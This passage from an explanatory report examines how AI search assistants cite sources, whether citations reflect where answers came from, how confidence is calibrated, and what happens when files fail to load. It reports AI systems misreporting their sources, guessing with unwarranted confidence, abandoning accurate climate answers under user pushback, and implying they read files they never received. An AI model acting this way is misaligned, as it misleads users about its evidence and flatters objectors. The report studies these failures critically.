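| Xu and colleagues | Claim | Every page the overview cites | No effect if any cited page supports it |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Statement | Its own citations | Counted separately |

The failure rate depends heavily on whether one counts claims or whole overviews. Xu and colleagues found full support for every claim in 41.9 percent of the overviews they could check, so 58 percent had at least one failure, although only 11 percent of claims failed. An average overview contains about 13 claims, so if failures were spread at random, only about 22 percent of overviews would be free of them. Failures evidently cluster in some overviews. The 31 percent of news answers with significant sourcing problems is a share of answers, not claims, so comparing it with the 11 percent for AI Overviews doesn't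 show that Google's summaries are three times as reliable.

Claims without citations matter nearly as much. If Agnoli and colleagues had counted them as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues did, their estimate of the share of supported claims would have dropped from 56.7 to about 40 percent. That is lower than the 51.5 percent Liu and colleagues reported in 2023, but it doesn't show that AI search has declined, because the health questions are harder and the scorers were different.

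Comparing a claim with every cited page is a reasonable way to test whether the overview as a whole departs from its sources, but it overstates what a user can check. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that citations alone aren't enough, because users must be able to determine whether a source supports the specific claim. If the support is on the sixth of eight cited pages and the link goes to the second, a user who follows the link won't find it.

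The two audits of AI Overviews are the best evidence about a current product. They suggest that the cited pages support most claims in answers to simple, popular searches, but fail to support claims far more often when the question is a long one about health. Neither audit tested the assistants that people use for extended research, which may search repeatedly and check their drafts.

### False, misattributed and overstated claims

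A single rate of unsupported claims combines errors that affect a user differently, and it misses some errors entirely.

A false claim can match the source it cites if the source is out of date. When a BBC journalist asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. A scorer who ignored the date would mark the claim as supported. Other false claims contradict their sources. Gemini wrote that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited describes the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. A reader who opened the link could catch the tariff mistake, but to catch the bird flu mistake she would also have to notice the article's date.

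A claim can be true even if the cited sources don't support it. Xu and colleagues describe an overview that listed AXS as a ticket seller for the 2026 Coachella festival, though none of the cited pages mentioned AXS. The claim may well be right, and someone who only wants a ticket loses little, but the cited pages give her no reason to believe it.

A misgrounded citation given as a bare link makes a true sentence look better supported than it is, but if the answer attributes the claim to the source in words, the sentence itself is false. Perplexity wrote that *Tagesschau*, a German television news programme, describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal. The cited *Tagesschau* page contains no such description. Even if the description is fair, readers may think less of *Tagesschau* for an opinion that isn't on the page.

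Claims that go beyond their source are the hardest to count. The cited page is on the right subject and may contain most of the same words, so a reader who glances at it will probably think it supports the claim. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where its Spanish source had suggested that he lacked "preparation". Scorers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a fair paraphrase. Perplexity made a clearer error about Elon Musk. It found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about whether he gave a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he did not.

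Opinions are especially easy to overstate, because an assistant only has to leave out who expressed them. When asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with Alexandr Vondra, a Czech politician.

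## Whether the answer came from the source it cites

Suppose an assistant writes, "The Centre Pompidou is closed until 2030," and links to the museum's press release. The press release supports the claim, so the citation would pass any audit that checks for support. But a model trained after the announcement could have written the sentence from what it learned in training, then added the link because the press release in its prompt matched. The link would still let readers confirm the closure, but it would mislead anyone who took the press release to be where the assistant got the claim.

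Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the answer came from the model's training and the model then found a matching document, the citation is "right for the wrong reason", though the reader sees the same text. They call this post-rationalisation. It can also produce an incorrect citation, for instance if the model cites a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there.

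Wallat and colleagues consider citations unfaithful by design if a separate program adds them after the answer is written. Citations that a model writes along with its answer might be faithful, but nothing guarantees it.

Researchers test whether a document influenced an answer by changing the retrieved documents. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. Altering the relevant fact in the cited document should make the model either change its statement or rely on something else, such as another document or its memory. Adding irrelevant material should not change the citation.

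They tested the second condition on Command R+, which Cohere trained to ground its answers in documents. After the model answered a question, they copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into another document and asked again. When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document in 12 percent of the cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer. The rate was 57 percent for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else. Two studies from 2026 use more careful versions of these tests.

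### Moving a citation with four words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages per question and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in its answer, added them to the end of a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, and ran the prompt again. The passage the model originally cited stayed in the prompt.

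One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about Ledger that mentions the role. Another of the five passages summarised an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of this summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

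An edit to a prompt can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the words added, so this test needs a control. In the main version, the control is the prompt without the four added words, which is identical to the original prompt. Khan and Bhuyan set the model to choose the most probable next word every time, so it repeats its original answer. That answer didn't cite that passage for that sentence, so the control rate is zero.

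In another version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan added the four words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited that passage 79 to 90 percent of the time. Without the added words, they cited it 100 percent of the time, because the researchers had chosen the passage on that basis. Without this control, the 79 to 90 percent would look like widespread post-rationalisation.

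In the main version, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0 percent of sentences on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions. It moved for 9.1 percent on QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers, and 14.8 percent on HAGRID, another set based on Wikipedia. On RAGTruth, which uses other web text, it moved for 2.9 percent. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether the kind of text or the longer answers explain the difference, so none of these figures is a general rate for the model.

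The experiment also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. This training did not make the citations any more faithful, which isn't surprising, since an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward. The agents' rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points, and the only difference too large to attribute to chance was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably have detected a change of about seven points. The agents normally run their own searches but here had to use five passages chosen for them, so the result might be different in ordinary use.

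Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions is unfaithful. The test doesn't quite establish this. Each run starts afresh, so the model can't tell that the four words came from its own earlier answer, and they might have influenced the new one. Khan and Bhuyan mention that citing the altered passage could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. A citation that doesn't change could also be unfaithful, because the model could have answered from memory and then picked the best match. The test does show that a few copied words can sometimes make the model cite a passage that doesn't answer the question instead of one that does.

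### Changing the fact on the page

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answers came from the retrieved passages. They chose a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and that it had answered from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded answers that gave neither number, and most of those that gave both.

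For example, when altered passages said that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 1037 but cited two of those passages. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated that date. The iPhone answer is wrong, but its citation is faithful because the passage supports the date and is where the model got it.

The researchers ran the test on six open models, with 800 questions for each:

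| Model | Answers that kept the original number | Of these, how many had a citation | Answers that flagged a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 | 0.9% |

The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. The four larger models cited sources for 89 to 100 percent of their answers from memory, about as often as for answers that followed the passages. Readers therefore could not tell from the presence of a citation whether an answer came from the passages or from memory.

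These rates depend heavily on how far the researchers moved the number. The table shows the default setting, which shifted years by 18 to 40. When Abbas and colleagues shifted them by only two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year in 4.6 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 8.5 percent. With shifts of 120 to 200 years, the rates were 16.3 and 17.6 percent. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects an unlikely date. A model that answers from memory when a page is wildly wrong may have been using the page when it was right.

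An early version of the test also produced rates that were much too high. It changed numbers in the text of the passages but not in their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might describe events in 2029. A model that gave the year as 2016 could have read it in the title. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

Abbas and colleagues found that scores from automatic support checkers did little to show whether an answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. They compared the scores in pairs containing one answer of each kind. If the scores revealed the source, the answer from memory should generally score lower. Their main checker scored it lower in 45 to 55 percent of pairs, depending on the model, which is no better than chance. Three other checkers did little better.

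Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the support check passes. This is convincing for ordinary pages, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree. But it can't explain the result here, because the altered passages disagreed with the answers. None of the passages cited in Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory contained the year the model gave. Anyone who looked for 1037 in the passage would have found 1866, so the checkers missed a wrong number. A better checker could fix that, but even a perfect one couldn't identify a post-rationalised citation to a page that supports the claim.

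In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number from the passages but also mentioned the true one and added that the source seemed wrong, which the researchers hadn't planned for. For example, when the passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model repeated that year but added that "this could be an error in the provided information". Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages because they repeat the false number. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate of answers from memory from 13.3 to 20.0 percent. But an answer that reports a conflict gives the reader a much better account of its grounds than one that gives a single number without mentioning the conflict.

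### How one model decides to cite

Tests on the documents can't show what happens inside the model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered simple factual questions. They asked each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They instructed the model to cite the document only for information it got from there.

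In one example, the question is "What is the capital of Uganda?" and the relevant document says that Kampala is. After writing "Kampala", the model can either open a citation or end the sentence. Van Dort and Heuss copied parts of the model's internal state between a run with the relevant document and a run without it, and measured how this shifted the model towards one option or the other. If copying a part from the run with the document makes a citation more likely in the other run, that part probably helps to produce citations.

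They found that an early layer of the network marks the word "Uganda" in the document, and that the mark carries over to the same word in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, swapping the internal state at that one word restored or removed the citation. Later layers combine this signal with others, and a citation appears only if enough of them are present. The internal state at the answer itself, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. The model seems to cite largely because the document and the question mention the same thing.

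The researchers could also change how often the model cited without much effect on its answers. When they made the parts of the model that promote citation 20 percent stronger, they restored over 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no change in how often the answers were right. Weakening other parts removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there.

Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing can be a separate process that runs in parallel with answering. That would explain why answers from memory have citations about as often as other answers do. But they didn't map the process that produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. Matching names is a reasonable way to find a relevant document, but it doesn't show whether the model used that document.

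A related experiment suggests that a model retains some information about how it answered. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models for facts such as the capital of France, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. When the document named Paris as the capital, the models attributed the answer to the document. When the document was a sentence about snow, they gave the same answer but attributed it to their own knowledge. Replacing the document after the model had answered never changed this attribution. But when the researchers copied the internal state left by the question and answer from one run into another, the attribution changed to match the run that the state came from, in every case they could test.

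So these models identify the source from a trace they form while answering, not by looking at the document again. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available, as the mark on "Uganda" might do. If it records only availability, a model would wrongly credit the document with an answer it would have given anyway.

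### Small models and current ones

Apart from Command R+, these are all small open models, and the leading assistants in December 2026 are far more capable. The trend within the Qwen family doesn't settle what to expect from them. The larger Qwen models, which have more knowledge to fall back on, kept the original number more often, but the largest was also the only one that regularly reported the conflict. Anyone who controls the passages can run the replacement test on a current model.

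Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, ran a similar test on five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used multiple-choice questions that all the models could answer correctly on their own, and added a document containing an argument for a wrong answer. Only about a third of the responses to the user mentioned the conflict, and GPT-5.4's did so most often. With Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models, the conflict often appeared in the reasoning, which many chat products hide, but not in the answer.

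Luo and colleagues gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a document with a false claim in it. The models flagged nearly all the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which a user is least likely to catch. These results show that current models still often fail to mention that a document contradicts what they know. The study didn't test citations, so it doesn't give a rate of unfaithful citing.

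In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether a page's formatting affects how often a model cites it. From real searches by an agent running on GPT-5.4, they picked 113 pairs of pages that appeared to support the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair twice, once as plain paragraphs and once with headings and lists, and had the model write its answer again with everything else unchanged. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer than the plain one, while the total number of citations didn't rise. It was unclear whether structure affected whether the model cited the page at all. When they ran a subset of cases twice with identical input, 15 percent of the decisions about whether to cite the page changed.

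A clear layout may also lead the model to draw more on a page, so this doesn't prove that the citations are unfaithful. But when two pages support a claim equally well, a link to one is weak evidence that the claim came from that page rather than the other.

### Knowing the fact and misreporting the source

An assistant can know what it says even when its answer doesn't come from the retrieved passages, as the Seljuk answer shows. The model had learned that the empire began in 1037, and it gave that date even though the passages put the beginning about eight centuries later. A historian who read the same passages would also keep the earlier date and suspect a misprint. Abbas and colleagues accept that a model that rejects an impossible date "is behaving well rather than badly".

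The answer gave the right date but wrongly cited as support two passages that contradicted it. If the model can know anything, it may well have known when the empire began, but it misreported how it knew. It could have written that the empire began in 1037 but that the retrieved passages give 1866, or given the date without a citation. Either response would meet Wallat and colleagues' first condition, which allows a model to keep its statement when the source changes, as long as it relies on something else.

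An assistant can also cite its source faithfully without knowing the answer. When Qwen2.5-7B dated the iPhone to 1967, it reported its source accurately but did not know the date, which was false. Whether a citation is faithful therefore doesn't establish whether the assistant knows the answer. Abbas and colleagues encountered the same distinction when they tried to detect answers from memory without altering the passages. Their best method compared the model's predictions with and without the passages, but it mostly detected whether the model already knew the fact. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 claims, but it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) traces the difficulty to overlap between retrieved documents and the training data.

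People also cite sources for things they already believed. A historian who has known the Seljuk date for thirty years may need a footnote, so she finds 1037 in a reference book and cites it, though the book played no part in forming her belief. No reader would feel deceived, because a scholarly footnote usually shows where readers can confirm a claim, not where the author learned it.

Her footnote is honest because the book could have changed what she wrote. If it had given 1040, she would have looked further, corrected the sentence or cited something else. A colleague who copies the same reference from someone else's bibliography without opening the book also has a supported citation, but only by luck. The model that wrote 1037 and cited passages that gave 1866 is more like the colleague, except that it had the text in its prompt.

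So writing the answer first isn't necessarily wrong. An assistant could draft a sentence from memory, compare it with the retrieved pages and keep the citation only if they agree. That would be close to what the historian does, as long as the assistant didn't claim to have learned the fact from the page. But the checker would at least have to be able to tell 1037 from 1866.

It matters whether an answer came from the page it cites, because most readers don't open the link and need the answer to change when the page does. In the summer of 2025, an assistant that gave the Centre Pompidou's opening hours from memory and linked to the museum's website would have been right, with a source that supported it. After the building closed that September, giving the same hours from memory would have sent visitors to a closed building, even though the linked website announced the closure. For a reader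 who opens the link and finds the claim there, the answer's origin may hardly matter. An answer from memory that matches the page could even be slightly better evidence than a copied one, because two sources agree, unless the model learned the fact from that same page.

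## Whether stated confidence matches the evidence the system has

An assistant can write "The Centre Pompidou is closed until 2030" whether its prompt contains the museum's press release or only an article about the building's architecture. A user could tell the two cases apart if the assistant sounded less sure in the second, but several experiments suggest that an assistant's stated confidence often doesn't match its evidence.

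### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be correct. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and, for each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

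ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

The sum runs over the groups, n is the number of answers in a group, and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions about museums:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 4 (80%) | 20 points |

Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. Its average confidence is 75 percent and it gets seven of the ten right, so a comparison of the two averages would make it look almost perfectly calibrated. ECE doesn't let overconfidence in one group cancel out underconfidence in another. (Ten answers are far too few for a real test, since a single extra right answer would change one of the gaps by 20 points.)

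A low ECE doesn't make an assistant's confidence useful. If the assistant in the table had given 70 percent confidence for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, but the user couldn't tell which three were wrong. The Brier score, another common measure, also depends on how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The assistant scores 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50 percent every time.

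Neither measure depends on the evidence the assistant has. If 70 percent of the museums in a guidebook close on Mondays, an assistant could answer "closed" for every museum in the book with 70 percent confidence and be perfectly calibrated, without any information about a particular museum.

### Where the confidence comes from

Developers can estimate a model's confidence from its behavior. With access to its internals, they can use the probabilities it computes while writing. Without that access, they can ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. If 12 of 16 answers say that a museum is closed, the estimated confidence is 0.75. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a small version of this test. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and told it to respond only if it knew. In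 three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date looked like a definite answer, and only comparing them showed that the model was guessing.

A developer or user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model generates "90 percent" the same way it generates any other text, and the number may not match its internal probabilities. Most users see only wording such as "is", "probably" or "I'm not sure", which is harder to score than either estimate because words like "probably" have no agreed percentage.

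The confidence a model states can differ considerably from the confidence implied by how consistently it answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, compared several confidence estimates for small open models, mostly of about seven billion parameters. For a Llama model answering English questions without any passages, the agreement between 16 answers gave a Brier score of 0.127, where lower is better. Four prompts that asked the model for a number gave scores from 0.225 to 0.445. Agreement was therefore a better indicator of the model's reliability than the confidence it stated. No method was always best, though. With ten irrelevant passages in the prompt, one of the stated numbers was better calibrated than the agreement between answers.

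### When the passages do not settle the question

Retrieval should make an assistant more confident when it finds the answer and less confident when it doesn't. To test this, researchers need to know whether the retrieved passages settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient context for a question if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in them. Passages that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory don't qualify. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend does settle it.

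Context can be sufficient even if the plausible answer it supports is false. The tourism page's old timetable is sufficient for the question about Monday opening, even though it leads to the wrong answer, while an accurate article about the building's architecture is insufficient. Joren and colleagues chose this definition partly so that a system can apply it before anyone knows the right answer. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each case, and its labels matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

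They then tested several models on three sets of questions. Retrieval improved accuracy overall, but it also made the models decline less often:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Joren and colleagues suggest that having any passages at all may make a model more confident. These figures are weak evidence for that because they include questions the passages did answer, which a model should stop declining once it has the passages. Gemini's 100 percent can hardly reflect what it knew and may have more to do with the prompt's wording.

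The better evidence comes from the questions with insufficient context, which the models often answered wrongly when they should have declined, especially when the answer required combining several facts. Insufficient context is common in such questions. The passages were insufficient for 55.4 percent of those in Musique, a standard set. An assistant in that position can cite relevant-looking text from its prompt, but the text doesn't support a definite answer.

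Yet the leading models were also right on 35 to 62 percent of the questions with insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases the model's memory supplied the whole answer, or the part missing from the passages. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the passages, this was a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. The system's sources and memory together may support such an answer well, even if the sources alone don't.

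For this reason Joren and colleagues don't recommend declining whenever the passages are insufficient. Instead, they trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the answering model's own confidence, and had the system decline when the predicted risk was too high. This raised the share of right answers by 2 to 10 percent among the questions the system still answered. Training models on examples that ended in "I don't know" worked less well, and those models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

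Better passages can help more than better confidence estimates. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that web search did little to help models judge political claims in a test. Giving them summaries of articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. These summaries were unusually helpful evidence, since a fact-check normally includes a verdict on the claim.

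### Declining the wrong questions

Zhou and colleagues controlled the passages more tightly. They first worked out which questions a model could usually answer from memory, then gave it no passages, ten irrelevant ones, or one relevant passage among nine irrelevant ones. The irrelevant passages resembled the question in wording or subject, as a near miss from a search engine would. For the questions that Qwen2.5-7B could usually answer from memory, the results were:

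| Passages in the prompt | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 0% | 21.7% |
| Ten irrelevant | 14.5% | 35.5% | 50.0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 98.7% | 0% | 1.3% |

A failed search was therefore much worse than no search. It led the model to decline questions it could have answered from memory, and to answer even more of them incorrectly. Its refusals were also no better than random, because only half were for questions it couldn't answer from memory, and about half of all the questions were of that kind.

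When all the retrieved passages were irrelevant, the model was strongly overconfident in the answers it did give. A relevant passage improved both accuracy and calibration, and the model then tended to be slightly underconfident, except on questions it couldn't answer from memory.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Joren and colleagues, whose models declined less often with retrieval. Without passages, Claude and Gemini usually declined to answer, but Qwen almost never did, so its rate of declining had little room to fall. Joren and colleagues also used a mixture of helpful and unhelpful passages. In both experiments, an assistant's willingness to answer was a poor guide to whether its passages contained the answer.

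Training the model to decline more often didn't reliably solve this. R-tuning teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong. With ten irrelevant passages, it raised the share of wrongly declined questions from 35.5 to 67.8 percent. Another method trained the model with irrelevant passages in the prompt and rewarded it for answering from memory when it could. This lowered the share to 27.0 percent, but the model did worse than the original when it had a relevant passage. The best-calibrated versions never declined a question. So a system's confidence estimates can fit its accuracy fairly well even if it doesn't use them to decide when to decline.

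Zhou and colleagues got better results by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. If its uncertainty was low without them, the model could answer from its training instead of relying on a bad search. A commercial assistant could do something similar, though running the model many times for each question would be expensive.

### Full Fact's repeated questions

Both experiments used models that developers have since replaced. More recently, in October 2026, Full Fact, an independent UK fact-checking charity, published the first report of a new benchmark. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's fact checkers and data scientists describe asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* puts the number of models at five. For the first report, the team manually compared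 the repeated answers to 22 questions with its own benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Full Fact scores answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, but has no separate score for confidence. Consistency covers whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and when someone rephrases the question. Transparency includes whether it communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits, and timeliness includes whether it recognises that its knowledge may be out of date. Annotators judge these last two from the wording, which is what users see, but their judgements don't produce a calibration error.

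The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In those cases the chatbot may have had good evidence for a narrower claim. If a rule applies in England, the error is leaving out "in England", which a general expression of doubt would not correct.

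Clear failures of consistency were less common. Full Fact found a handful, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer. Asking a question every day resembles the agreement test that Zhou and colleagues used, except that the web can change between days. An answer that changes because the government has announced a new policy is a good sign. But if the facts stay the same and the chatbot is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday in the same assured tone, its tone on Sunday was misleading, which someone who asks only once can't discover.

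The benchmark shows that overconfidence remains a problem in widely used products, but with 22 questions, some chosen because they are contentious, it can't measure how often chatbots are overconfident in general. An earlier trial had similar results. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before it had published articles about them and afterwards, when a correction was available.

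AI assistants can also change their answers without new evidence. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which every model tested gave up accurate answers about the climate after users objected, though the objections were little if any evidence about the climate. The reversals may reflect something like politeness, but a reader who sees an assistant back down will naturally conclude that its first answer had weak support.

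### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. They compare a model that always signals uncertainty correctly with an otherwise identical model that guesses whenever it is unsure. The guessing model will score higher, although it is less trustworthy.

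Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model fails to learn some facts. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well will produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. A model that only wrote "I don't know" would avoid them, but it would be useless for predicting text. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis also applies to systems with search. A search can find a birthday that the model never learned, but when it finds nothing, the model must still either guess or say that it doesn't know.

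Their remedy is to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. One way is to set a confidence threshold *t* and tell the model about it. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

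Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only when *p* is greater than *t*. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Average score under right-or-wrong scoring | Average score when an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A developer could choose a higher threshold for questions where mistakes are dangerous. At t = 0.9, which might suit questions about drug doses, the system loses nine points for each error.

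The rule works only if the system can estimate its chance of being right. The assistant in the ten-answer example would answer the five questions on which it was 90 percent confident and decline the rest. It would get three right and two wrong, scoring 3 − 6 = −3. Because it is badly calibrated, it would decline the five questions on which it would have scored higher, 4 − 3 = 1. In principle, repeated training with such penalties could also improve its estimates, since it would lose points each time it was confident and wrong.

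The incentive account is plausible, and it fits how rarely most assistants declined in the tests by the EBU and BBC and the Tow Center. But benchmarks may not be the only cause. Developers might also reward guessing because customers may prefer an assistant that always has an answer. The retrieval experiments also suggest that a model can have trouble telling a passage that contains the answer from one that merely resembles it. Better scoring would encourage models to make that distinction, but doesn't guarantee that they can make it reliably.

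### Too much hedging

A heavy penalty for errors could also produce an assistant that qualifies everything, which would prevent some false impressions of what it knows but create others. Suppose the assistant has the museum's own announcement of its closure in the prompt and writes, "The Centre Pompidou may be closed, but I'm not certain." A user who expects the assistant to be as informative as it can will assume that it found only weak or conflicting evidence. She may then waste time looking for a better source or risk going to the museum. The answer misrepresents the assistant's evidence, just as a flat answer based on a guess would.

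Constant hedging also doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Claiming 70 percent confidence every time has the same problem, though it may be accurate on average. Declining too readily withholds correct answers. If Joren and colleagues' models had declined to answer whenever their passages were insufficient, users would have lost all the correct answers the models gave in those cases.

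These are reasons to hedge selectively, and they don't excuse an assistant that never hedges. A hedge is most useful when it identifies what is missing. "The retrieved pages describe the building but don't give its opening days" tells a user much more than "I'm not sure", and the user or a developer can check it. If the pages don't settle the question but the model has an answer from memory, it can give that answer and say that the pages don't confirm it.

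The old timetable needs a different warning. It answers the question clearly enough that it would pass a check for sufficient context, and an assistant could be almost certain that it had read the page correctly without knowing whether the page is still right. Unlike a single percentage or a "probably", a reply such as "A tourism page lists Monday hours, but it has no date" would separate the assistant's confidence in its reading from its confidence about the museum's hours.

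## Claims to have read or checked, and how misleading answers are tested

An assistant can misread a page only if it received one. Sometimes a link leads to a login screen, an upload fails or a search tool returns an error, and the assistant answers anyway. Suppose a user attaches the Centre Pompidou's press release and asks how long the works will last, but the file never reaches the model. It might give any of these replies:

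| Reply | What it states about the file | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the press release. The works will last until 2030." | The assistant read it (false) | The date comes from it (false) |
| "The press release gives 2030 as the end of the works." | It contains this date (true, by luck) | The assistant found the date there (false) |
| "The works will last until 2030." | Nothing | The answer comes from the file (false) |
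| "I can't open the file, but I believe the works will last until 2030." | The assistant couldn't open it (true) | Nothing false |

All four replies give the right year, so they would all pass a test of accuracy. Only the first contains a false statement, but the second and third would also leave the user thinking the assistant had read her file.

*AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by Claude and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), describes how uploads can fail without the model receiving an error message. For example, a scanned PDF may contain no text, or the system may cut off a long file. Even without an error message, a request to summarise "the attached file" with no file in the prompt strongly suggests that something went wrong.

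### Missing images and broken tools

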